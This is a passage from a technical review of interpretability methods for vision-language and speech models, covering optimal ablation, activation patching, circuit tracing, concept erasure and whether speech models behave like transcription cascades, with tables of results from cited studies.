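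To remove a component from a running network, the experimenter has to replace its output with some other value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways this replacement can do damage. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if the replacement for a head's output comes from a photograph of a green light, the model may answer "green" because it received evidence for green rather than because it lacked evidence for red. A replacement may also be incompatible with the rest of the network and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

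Their remedy is to use the constant that does the least damage. Write M(X) for the intact model's prediction on input X, and M(X, a) for its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ℓ(M(X, a), M(X))],

where ℓ measures the discrepancy between the two predictions. Any other replacement that ignores the input does at least as much damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and no constant does less damage than a*. The extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

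Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's damage | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the test inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
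| Value from a random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched sentence with different names (counterfactual) | 88.9% | 1 |

The shares are for the median component, and the last column gives rank correlations. The median component looks about nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from the counterfactual method, so the choice of replacement can change which part appears responsible.

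Optimal ablation needs a balanced set of test inputs. If nine out of ten traffic lights in the test are red, the optimal constant may stand for "red", and the component that carries the colour would then look almost unnecessary.

### Why removing the connector is uninformative

In a model such as LLaVA, the backbone receives all its information about the image through the connector. If an investigator replaces the connector's entire output with a constant, the answer can depend only on the question, and accuracy falls to roughly the blind baseline. The size of the drop measures how much the image was helping, not how well the connector works.

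Ablation can mislead by making a broken part look harmless, because removing that part may not lower accuracy. Imagine two systems that can guess a lamp's colour correctly half the time without seeing it. One has a flawless connector and answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, so ablating the connector lowers its accuracy by 40 points. The other has a connector that loses the colour completely, so it answers 50 per cent correctly with or without the connector. Removing the whole encoder has the same problem.

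### Patching between two pictures

Activation patching avoids this by keeping an image in place and changing one fact about it. With the traffic light, the procedure is as follows:

1. Prepare two photographs that differ only in the colour of the lamp, and check that the model answers both correctly.
2. Run the model on the red photograph and store its internal vectors.
3. Run it on the green photograph and record D, the score of "red" minus the score of "green".
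4. Run the green photograph again, but overwrite the vectors at one chosen site with those stored from the red run, and let the later layers continue from there.
5. Compute the share of the difference that the patch restores, (D_patched − D_green) / (D_red − D_green).
6. Repeat this at other sites and with other pairs of photographs, then exchange the roles of red and green.

If D is 3 for the red photograph, −3 for the green one and 1 after the patch, patching the site restores 4/6, or 67 per cent, of the difference.

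The site can be in any module: the lamp's patches inside the encoder, its visual tokens after the connector, the same positions at some layer of the backbone, or the position where the answer forms. It should not be all the visual tokens at once, because both runs use the same question, so overwriting every visual token at the backbone's input reproduces the red run exactly. This always restores 100 per cent, which is as uninformative as removing the connector.

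Investigating an actual error requires stored vectors from a case that the model gets right. Suppose a model calls a small, blurred red lamp green. The investigator can sharpen the lamp in the photograph, run the model on the new version, and patch the lamp's visual tokens from that run into the original one. If the answer changes to "red", the backbone can use good evidence, and the investigator can examine the encoder and connector next. If the model answers correctly on the sharpened photograph but the patch does not correct the original answer, the evidence may have reached the backbone through other tokens.

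Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) used image pairs of this kind in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* to study LLaVA-1.5 7B and BLIP, an earlier model whose text layers draw on the image through cross-attention. The pairs came from three labelled collections and differed in an object or action, in an object's state, or in a facial expression. One photograph might show a puppy lying on grass and the other a goat doing the same, with a question offering both animals as answers. For comparison, the researchers also changed the answer options in the text but kept the image the same.

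Changing the image made the middle layers of both models look important. When Golovanevsky and colleagues instead added random noise to the image vectors, as earlier work had done, only the last layer stood out. They regard the noise result as misleading because noise produces vectors unlike those of any real picture. Their own image pairs are also imperfectly controlled, since the two photographs often have different backgrounds, but BLIP gave a similar pattern when they edited a single photograph with an image generator.

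They then patched individual attention heads. Three heads in BLIP and a larger group in LLaVA had effects more than two standard deviations above average on every task. Seven of the LLaVA heads mattered whether the image or the text had changed. One BLIP head links a word to the part of the image that shows it, while the seven LLaVA heads mainly reduce attention to uninformative image patches that otherwise attract a lot of it. All these heads are in the layers that process text, so the study shows where the models use visual information but does not compare those layers with the image encoder.

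Patching a whole vector transfers everything in it, including facts that the investigator did not mean to change. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a more selective exchange:

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_green + D Q h_red].

Q is a trained rotation that gathers the fact of interest into a few coordinates, D selects those coordinates, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. Suppose the green lamp's vector has redness 0.1 and brightness 0.8, and the red lamp's has redness 0.9 and brightness 0.3. An ordinary patch changes both of the green lamp's numbers, whereas the selective patch raises its redness to 0.9 and leaves its brightness at 0.8. Grant tested the method on small networks trained to count and on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, and extended it to exchanges between two different models.

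### Visual information that arrives too late

Patching has also produced an explanation that attributes errors to the encoder and backbone together. It began with text-only models. To name the mother of the inventor of the transistor, a language model has to identify the inventor and then recall who his mother was. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that lower layers work out the inventor's name and upper layers use it to find the answer. If the name emerges in too high a layer, the layers that hold the needed fact may already have run. In the paper's back-patching experiments, feeding vectors from a later layer into an earlier one often produced the correct answer.

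In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B five tasks, such as counting and arithmetic, presenting the same content once as a picture and once as text. The models usually did better on the text. For each version, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer when all other heads and neurons were given values from a different prompt.

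The circuits for pictures and text shared few components. The average overlap, corrected for chance, was close to zero at the positions holding the picture or its text equivalent, 12 per cent at the question's positions and 38 per cent at the answer position. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer between the two circuits did little harm to performance, so these parts did much the same work in both circuits despite using different components. Swapping the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent was as bad for performance as using random components.

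Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens came to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the model had passed information from them to the question's positions. They therefore copied the visual tokens' vectors from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

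Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, and the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases. They also report the best of many layer combinations for each task, so part of the 4.6-point gain may be luck. Gains on factual questions were only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examines how models answer factual questions, such as which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. When the glacier's name appears as text, early layers of the backbone retrieve facts about it at the positions of the name, and later layers carry "Argentina" to the answer. When the glacier appears only in a photograph, a LLaVA-type model identifies it in the middle layers, after the early layers that would have supplied the country. The computation runs through the layers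 once, in order, so it cannot return to those early layers.

The encoder supplies enough information for the system to name the glacier, and the backbone can produce the country when given the name. The failure arises because the glacier's identity is not yet in a form the backbone can use at the depth where it retrieves facts. An engineer could repair this in any of the three modules, as with colour stored in a form that the backbone cannot decode.

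Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 systems with their language models on 1,000 factual questions each. They kept a question only if the system had correctly named what was in the picture, which excluded recognition failures. Eleven systems did worse when shown the picture than their language models did when given the name. The table shows results for five of the 14, with and without an instruction to reason in writing before answering.

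| System | Language model, given the name | System, given the picture | Language model, reasoning first | System, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Reasoning in writing usually helped the systems more than it helped their language models. The late-arrival explanation predicts this, because once the system has written the glacier's name, the name passes through the early layers as text. LLaVA-1.5 7B was an exception and lost a point.

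The full comparison pairs LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 2 Chat as the text-only model, but LLaVA-1.5 was built on Vicuna, a different descendant of Llama 2. Some of the gap could come from differences between these two language models. The gap is even larger for LLaVA-MORE, which is compared with the language model it was built on.

### How strong is the evidence for late arrival?

Venhoff and colleagues first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of many patches at once from gradients, to find the layers that matter. They added random noise to the visual tokens, or to the name in the text version, and for each layer multiplied the change in its output by the sensitivity of the final prediction to that output. In every text-only model, early layers mattered at the name's positions and middle-to-late layers mattered at the last positions. When the input was a picture, Gemma 3 12B and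 Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed the same pattern, but in the three LLaVA-type models only the middle-to-late layers at the last positions mattered.

According to Golovanevsky and colleagues, this kind of noise makes only the last layer of BLIP and LLaVA look important. So the missing early site in the LLaVA-type models could be partly an artefact. The early site did appear in two other models under the same treatment, which is some evidence against this, though noise may not affect all models alike.

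In a more direct test, the researchers took 100 questions for each LLaVA-type model. The language model had answered these questions correctly from the name, but the full system had answered them wrongly from the picture. The researchers copied the outputs of the language model's early MLP layers at the name's positions into the full system's early layers. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to randomly chosen positions corrected 16 per cent, and back-patching corrected 13 per cent.

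The 35 per cent result shows that these early outputs can supply what is missing. It is less clear that timing was the problem, because the outputs came from a run that had already retrieved facts about the subject, possibly including the answer. The researchers also chose the position where the patch would most favour the language model's answer, which gave this method an advantage over random positions. Back-patching tests timing more directly because it adds nothing from outside the system, and it did no better than random patching.

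The third piece of evidence came from probes that Venhoff and colleagues trained to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed, using the average of the vectors at the question's positions. In the LLaVA-type models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL it was high throughout.

These probes show when the object's identity reaches the question, which may be later than when it becomes readable in the visual tokens. *LatentLens* found that visual tokens already resemble middle-layer text when they enter the backbone. This suggests refining the late-arrival account, since much of the information may be present from the start but in a form that the early layers can barely use.

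The refinement would also help reconcile the two studies on Gemma 3 12B. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model's visual tokens resemble the matching text only in its late layers, while Venhoff and colleagues could read the object's identity from its early layers. Both results can be right, because a linear probe can read a fact from vectors that don't resemble text at all.

Late arrival cannot explain most factual errors in one newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. In *GraphSeer* (2026), the model named the subject of a photograph for 35 per cent of the queries on one benchmark and 47 per cent on another, but answered only 6 and 11 per cent correctly from the photograph. Putting the name in the question raised these figures only to 8 and 14 per cent. Supplying the relevant facts raised them to 15 and 22 per cent, so missing knowledge was a larger problem than timing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is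 Not Enough* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that even in text-only models, higher layers often fail to use an intermediate name that the model has correctly retrieved.

### Tracing a path from the image to a word

Patching tests one site at a time. Circuit tracing tries to map the whole route from the visual tokens to a word. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, did this for Gemma 3 4B. They trained a transcoder for each layer of the backbone, a wide substitute for the layer's MLP that imitates its output with only 48 active features at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Mars". With attention patterns and other nonlinear steps frozen at their values for one prompt, the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

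A(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight of the path from s to t),

and the contributions arriving at t add up to its input. Human experts then group the features into a readable diagram.

In one test, the model completed "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. The researchers suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on features they had found with a picture of Earth, and the output changed to Earth-related words. This is good evidence that the features influence the answer, although the researchers ran the test on the model with its MLPs replaced and judged the results by inspection rather than a score.

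They also traced a picture of a hand with six fingers, which the model described as having five. They attribute the error to both modules, saying that the encoder seems to emphasise the general idea of a hand and that the backbone amplifies this until the model answers "five". The tracing supports only the claim about the backbone, because the diagram begins at the visual tokens. For the encoder they relied on maps of its attention, which they say are hard to read and sometimes highlight the wrong region. Nobody has yet shown by intervention how much of the six-finger error comes from the encoder.

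In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) traced the same model, also within the backbone. When they removed the image patches that their method rated most important for a word, the word's probability fell. For questions that don't depend on the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", removing the top-rated patches made almost no difference. They then used a classifier to try to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones by the shape of the traced paths. On 150 answers it reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. This is too weak for diagnosing individual errors.

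Interventions reveal more about where a fault originates when researchers combine them with a matched comparison. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) studies models that convert an image into entries from a fixed codebook, much as text is converted into vocabulary entries. It locates a group of early attention components in the backbone, and ablating them makes the models less likely to mention objects that are not in the picture. The researchers also built models that differed in a single design choice, with equal training compute. They concluded that this circuit, although located in the backbone's weights, results from the codebook design and the pretraining that goes with it.

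### Comparing parts of different sizes

The measured effect of an intervention grows with the size of the site. One attention head may restore 5 per cent of the difference between two pictures, while the encoder's whole output restores 100 per cent by construction, so these percentages cannot be used to rank the head against the encoder. Component counts are also hard to compare. Nikankin and colleagues found circuits containing 7 per cent of the model's components for text and 15 per cent for pictures, a difference largely due to pictures taking up more positions. They corrected for size by subtracting the overlap of random circuits, and scored heads and neurons separately because neurons are far more numerous.

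The unit of analysis can also change the conclusion. For factual questions, Venhoff and colleagues compared whole attention and MLP blocks and found that Gemma 3 12B uses a similar pathway for pictures and names. Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and neurons for such questions and found almost no overlap where the model processes the picture or the name. Two inputs can pass through the same block and use different neurons inside it.

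Backup behaviour also makes the verdict depend on whether the test ablates components or restores them. In the invented traffic-light model, ablating head A leaves the margin at 3, which suggests that A is irrelevant. Starting with all three components ablated and restoring only A raises the margin from −3 to 1, two-thirds of the way back, which suggests that A is responsible for most of the margin. Ablation tests whether the model needs A when B is present, while restoration tests what A can do without B. If the model needed both heads, ablating either would lower the margin, but restoring either alone would not raise it.

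An investigator who suspects backup should therefore test in both directions and ablate the suspected parts together, as Takishita and colleagues did when they blocked attention in the encoder and the backbone at once. Ablating parts together is feasible when there are only a few large ones. But the ImageNet classifier that Shah and colleagues studied has 22,720 components, which form about 258 million pairs, so a search among its individual components would have to start from a shortlist.

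## Do speech models use the sound, or transcribe it and read the transcript?

In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate text-only language model answers from it. A speech model receives the recording, so it could also use tone of voice and other sounds that a transcript leaves out. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether speech models use this extra information or behave like cascades.

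Let A be the recording, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The recogniser works only from A, so the information about the answer that the transcript loses is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y) = I(A; Y | T).

When this quantity is close to zero, the transcript is enough for the task. It is usually enough for identifying the topic of a news story, but often not for detecting sarcasm. Billa hypothesizes that when the transcript is enough, a speech model and a cascade with the same backbone will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

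The definition implies only that an ideal reader of the transcript could do as well as an ideal listener. Two imperfect systems with the same information can still disagree, so the hypothesis needs testing.

### Matching the backbone

Billa compared four speech models with cascades, which transcribe the speech with Whisper and pass the transcript to a language model. For the three speech models with public weights (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal), one cascade used the same language model as the speech model's backbone. If the language models were different, a disagreement between the speech model and the cascade could come from how each handles audio or from how the language models reason.

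Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of questions on which two systems give the same answer and e is the share expected by chance. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five options each, Ultravox had a kappa of 0.65 with a cascade that used Qwen2.5-7B. With a cascade that used Llama 3.1 8B, Ultravox's own backbone, kappa rose to 0.78. If both systems spread their answers evenly over the five options, that is a rise from 72 to about 82 per cent agreement. The recogniser was the same in both cascades, so much of the apparent difference between listening and reading was a difference between language models.

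Some difference remained. Two cascades with the same backbone but recognisers of different sizes agreed with a kappa of 0.96 on these questions. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93, about as close as two cascades are to each other.

### What shared errors can prove

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both misclassified an AG News story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong topics, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. When both were wrong on other tests, they gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time on CommonsenseQA and 68 per cent on MELD, a set of questions about emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*.

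In 81 per cent of the joint errors on AG News, the transcription was correct. The cascade's recogniser therefore did not cause these errors, since Llama 3.1 received the right words and still chose the wrong topic. Ultravox has the same backbone and made the same mistakes, so it is reasonable to infer that its errors also originated in the backbone.

Some of the agreement arises because certain wrong answers are easy to give. For example, both systems classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business, while the official label was science and technology. Almost any competent classifier might do the same. Comparing the agreement with chance is therefore too weak a test, and a better control is a cascade with a different backbone. Billa found that pairs with the same backbone consistently shared more wrong answers than pairs with different backbones, and only this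 excess is evidence that the backbone contributes to the agreement.

Even a large excess would not prove that Ultravox transcribes speech internally. If its connector conveyed the gist of a story in a form unlike words, Llama 3.1 could still separate business stories from technology stories as it would from a transcript. The measure also excludes errors that only one of the systems makes, and a fault in the audio route would be most likely to appear among those errors.

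Shared errors can also come from misrecognised speech. In one CommonsenseQA example, both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, 66 per cent of shared errors involved a faulty transcript.

### Why Qwen2-Audio diverged

Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its cascade. Kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks where a transcript suffices. On film reviews, it fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when Billa switched to the supposedly matched backbone. Billa concludes that the model processes sentiment differently from a cascade.

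However, the backbones may not have matched. Billa gives Qwen2-Audio's backbone as Qwen2-7B, but *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives it as Qwen-7B, and *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) gives it as Qwen2.5-7B. If Billa's identification is wrong, the comparison still has the confound it was designed to remove. Billa also attributes the divergence partly to a cross-attention design, whereas Koduru and colleagues describe an ordinary linear connector.

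A backbone can also change during assembly. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, studied why speech models usually do worse on spoken questions than their original language models do on the same questions in writing. Write Q for the original language model's predictions of the next word and P for the speech model's. They measured two quantities, each averaged over many passages:

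- forgetting = D(Q given text ‖ P given text)
- misalignment = D(P given text ‖ P given the same content partly as speech)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Across versions of a 3-billion-parameter model trained in different ways, misalignment accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in performance on speech, and taking forgetting into account as well explained little more of it. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Understanding the Modality Gap* that speech models lose some ability on text, but that the gap in performance between spoken and written input is larger.

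An investigator can use the first quantity to check whether a matched comparison is valid. If the speech model and the released language model answer written questions differently, they no longer share a backbone in the sense the comparison requires.

### Is there a transcript inside?

Billa applied the logit lens to the positions that hold the audio. At Ultravox's last layer, 34 per cent of the resulting words and word fragments appeared in the true transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, this share peaked at 23 per cent.

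To test whether this text was enough to explain Ultravox's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 as a transcript. On news topics, which a few keywords are enough to identify, the copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more than the Whisper cascade did (0.94 against 0.93). But it answered only 33.1 per cent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 66.9 per cent for Ultravox, and did no better than guessing on film reviews. Ultravox must have used information that the lens did not show for these other tasks, so Billa's claim that the literal transcript emerges inside the model is too strong.

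### Erasing the text

Billa then tried to show that the models need their internal text, using a method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Given vectors x and a concept z, such as the characters being spoken, LEACE finds the linear edit r that

minimises E‖r(x) − x‖² subject to Cov(r(x), z) = 0.

The edit changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict z from them better than a constant guess would. It removes at most as many directions as z has dimensions. Billa applied it at nine layers at once, on every pass through the model, including those that produce the answer.

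These are the results for Ultravox, as percentages of correct answers:

| What Billa erased | Directions | News topics | Film reviews | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 |
| Text (labels for the first word) | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Character sequence | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 |
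| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 |
| *Guessing* | | *25* | *50* | *20* |

Billa takes the collapse in the second row as proof that text representations are causally necessary. But a model that had only lost the content of the recording could still guess, and would be right about half the time on film reviews. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. That would be unsurprising, because the answer is text and the edit also applied while the model was writing it. Billa had already left out one part of the standard method because it made the models collapse during generation.

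The random control is inconclusive. Removing random directions lowered Ultravox's CommonsenseQA score by 12 points and Qwen2-Audio's by 13, so removing this many directions reduces performance regardless of what they represent. The control is also weak, because 159 random directions in a space of about 4,096 dimensions contain roughly 4 per cent of the variation on average, whereas directions that predict words may contain far more.

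Erasing the character sequence is more informative, because on two tasks Ultravox still scored well above guessing. It lost 22 points on film reviews and 26 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 2 and 12 when random directions were erased. This is fair evidence that directions related to text affect the answers. But the damage is not specific to text. Erasing pitch and energy, only two directions, lowered the scores by 16 and 20 points on the same tasks, where tone should hardly matter. Billa suggests that the synthetic voices used for these tasks may explain this, since a probe for pitch could be picking up artefacts of speech synthesis.

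In Qwen2-Audio, erasing the character sequence reduced accuracy to zero on all three tasks, so here too the erasure may have broken the model's ability to answer. The test would be more convincing if it erased the sequence only at the audio positions. It should also score the probabilities the model assigns to the offered answers, so that the model cannot fail to respond. Running the same erasure on written questions would show how much of the drop in accuracy is unrelated to speech.

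### Tone that models encode but seldom use

Billa found that linear probes could still recover energy and pitch in the late layers of both models. At the last layer of Ultravox, the probes explained 83 per cent of the variation in energy and 31 per cent in pitch. Erasing both features lowered Ultravox's score by only 3 points on the emotion questions and 4 on MUStARD, a set of sarcasm questions. Both sets use natural voices, so this supports Billa's view that the model retains these features without using them much. But linear methods could miss tone that the model encodes in another form.

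*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested tone more directly, using recordings in which actors spoke neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with different emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the emotion correctly 34.0 per cent of the time from the audio alone. Random guessing with the same preferences among the answers would have scored 10.9 per cent, so the model was using tone to some extent. Adding the written transcript lowered its score to 19.8 per cent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9 to 41.7 per cent. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, all five audio models scored between 15.7 and 22.7 per cent, not far above guessing.

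Koduru and colleagues used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles. Probes on the late encoder layers of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni identified the style 82 to 85 per cent of the time, and probes after the connector were still about 80 per cent accurate. But when the models were asked to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7 per cent. Qwen2-Audio recognised 1 per cent of whispers, and Qwen2.5-Omni 94 per cent. Qwen2-Audio's descriptions depended almost entirely on the words, so its disagreement with Billa's cascade does not mean that it was using the sound of the voice.

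Qwen2.5-Omni used style more than Qwen2-Audio, but the probes would have suggested the opposite. At the end of the backbone, they did slightly better on Qwen2-Audio (79 per cent) than on Qwen2.5-Omni (74 per cent). Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference in behaviour to training, because Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech. That is plausible, but the two models also have different connectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

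As with images, the evidence can be missing from the encoder. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined 11 combinations of a model and a set of recordings. In seven, the backbone represented the tone but the answers reflected it only partly or not at all. But on one set of emotional recordings, probes on Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder never exceeded 52 per cent, compared with about 72 per cent for the other three models, so there the fault seems to lie in the encoder.

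In a gentler intervention than erasure, Peng and Nuchged took the average difference between the backbone's vectors for angry and neutral speech and added it at the position where the answer forms. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised the share of angry recordings recognised as angry from 37 to 100 per cent. Across their tests, adding the difference strongly enough also switched the answer for some recordings of the opposite class. The difference can therefore control the answer, but the experiment does not show how much the unaltered model relies on it.

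Banerjee and colleagues instead reduced the influence of the competing text. They gave models recordings along with written claims that contradicted the voice, for example that a female speaker was male. On average, six models followed the text on 78 per cent of such items. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe placed after the connector identified the speaker's gender perfectly, yet the model almost always repeated the claim. When the model answered freely, blocking attention in the middle layers from the words of its answer to the claim cut the rate at which it repeated the claim from 100 to 38 per cent. The evidence in the voice was thus strong enough to determine many answers once the text had less influence.

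Strengthening the audio has had mixed results. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reported that back-patching the audio vectors reduced the preference for text when the spoken and written words conflicted. Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 300 similar items with newly synthesised speech; it helped on 14 and hurt on 12. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) compared repairs to different modules. Training the connector on conflicting examples increased the preference for text by 26.5 per cent, whereas training LoRA weights in the backbone reduced it by 23.9 per cent.

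### Noise

Billa found cascades more robust to noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the cascade with Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the tasks that can be done from a transcript alone, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on film reviews and CommonsenseQA. On film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind. Billa compared every speech model with the same cascade, so these figures do not separate the effect of the audio route from that of the backbone.

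Two later studies found the opposite. Both approximately matched the backbones by comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

| Task | Speech model, clean | Cascade, clean | Speech model, heavy noise | Cascade, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands | 99.3% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 60.2% |
| Purpose of a request to a home assistant | 86.0% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 26.1% |
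| Korean questions about a passage | 76.1% | 72.3% | 55.5% | 45.6% |

The first two rows come from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026). In one case, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate "feet", while the speech model turned down the heat. The speech model also made mistakes, such as playing rock when the user asked for rap, and its advantage on such details was less consistent. The two studies share authors and test one model family, but they are enough to show that poor robustness to noise is not a general property of speech models.

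Cascades still lead on some tasks. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) found them well ahead of systems that translate directly from audio, although the systems it ranked used different language models.

### Newer models

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much a recording contributes beyond its words. They had a synthetic voice read each transcript aloud, and subtracted a model's accuracy on these readings from its accuracy on the original recordings. On tasks that depend on the words, the gain was close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for the average of 19 open models, as Billa's hypothesis would predict. On other tasks they differed greatly:

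| Model | Speaker, emotion or scene: accuracy | Gain from recording | Stress, pitch or timing: accuracy | Gain from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 33.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7% | 18.3 | 34.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with LoRA | 69.5% | 30.3 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 |

Billa's description of speech models as "cascades in disguise" therefore does not fit Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fits the open models better on stress and pitch than on speaker and emotion. A second measure, the gain from adding the recording to a written transcript, gave a similar pattern, so the synthetic voices are unlikely to explain the result.

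The third row shows the effect of training LoRA weights in layers 2 to 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone on questions about how people speak. Accuracy on stress, pitch and timing more than doubled, while average accuracy on questions about the words stayed within a point of its earlier level. The new weights were all in the backbone, so the encoder and connector must already have been supplying much of the necessary information. The training questions had the same formats as many of the test questions, so the gains may not carry over fully to other tasks. On seven conversational emotion and sarcasm tasks whose formats were not in the training data, Qwen2.5-Omni improved by 4.3 points on average, but Gemma 4 12B lost 4.1 after similar training.

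## Which abilities, defects and safeguards does the whole inherit from each part?

Qwen2.5-Omni's gains on stress and pitch have a clear source, because only the LoRA weights in its backbone were new. Most abilities have a messier history, since developers combine several pretrained parts and then train some of them further. Investigators have four main ways to trace an ability to one part:

- They swap one part and train a new connector by the same procedure as before.
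- They restore the weights that a fine-tuned part had before assembly.
- They remove LoRA weights, which returns the backbone to its original state if nothing else in it has changed.
- They test the original language model alone, on a written version of the task.

Swapping the encoder also means retraining the connector, and the self-stitch controls of Mai and colleagues showed that retraining alone can produce most of a gain. A fair comparison therefore uses the old encoder with a connector retrained in the same way.

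Restoring the backbone's original weights needs no new connector, but the existing connector learned to supply vectors to the tuned backbone, and these may suit the original one poorly. If the system can no longer read charts after the restoration, the tuning may have supplied that ability, or the connector may not work well with the original backbone. Text-only questions avoid this ambiguity because they bypass the connector.

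*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) applies weight restoration to robot controllers, which developers make by training a vision-language model further to produce movements. The controllers had lost much of the original model's ability to describe a scene. The simplest remedy, averaging the original and tuned weights in the same proportion throughout the model, recovered only a little of that ability, and the robot failed every manipulation test at each of two mixing proportions. A less uniform merge recovered language and kept the robot working. Merging uses no new training data, so the recovered ability must have come from the original weights.

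### Learning from examples with a frozen language model

Language models can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this ability carries over to images. The researchers kept a 7-billion-parameter language model frozen and trained an image encoder from random weights so that the language model would produce the right captions. The encoder's only training data were about three million captioned pictures. They then had the combined system answer questions about photographs, a task that captions don't teach.

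| Version | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Same, with every picture blacked out | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned as well | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Whole system trained from random weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

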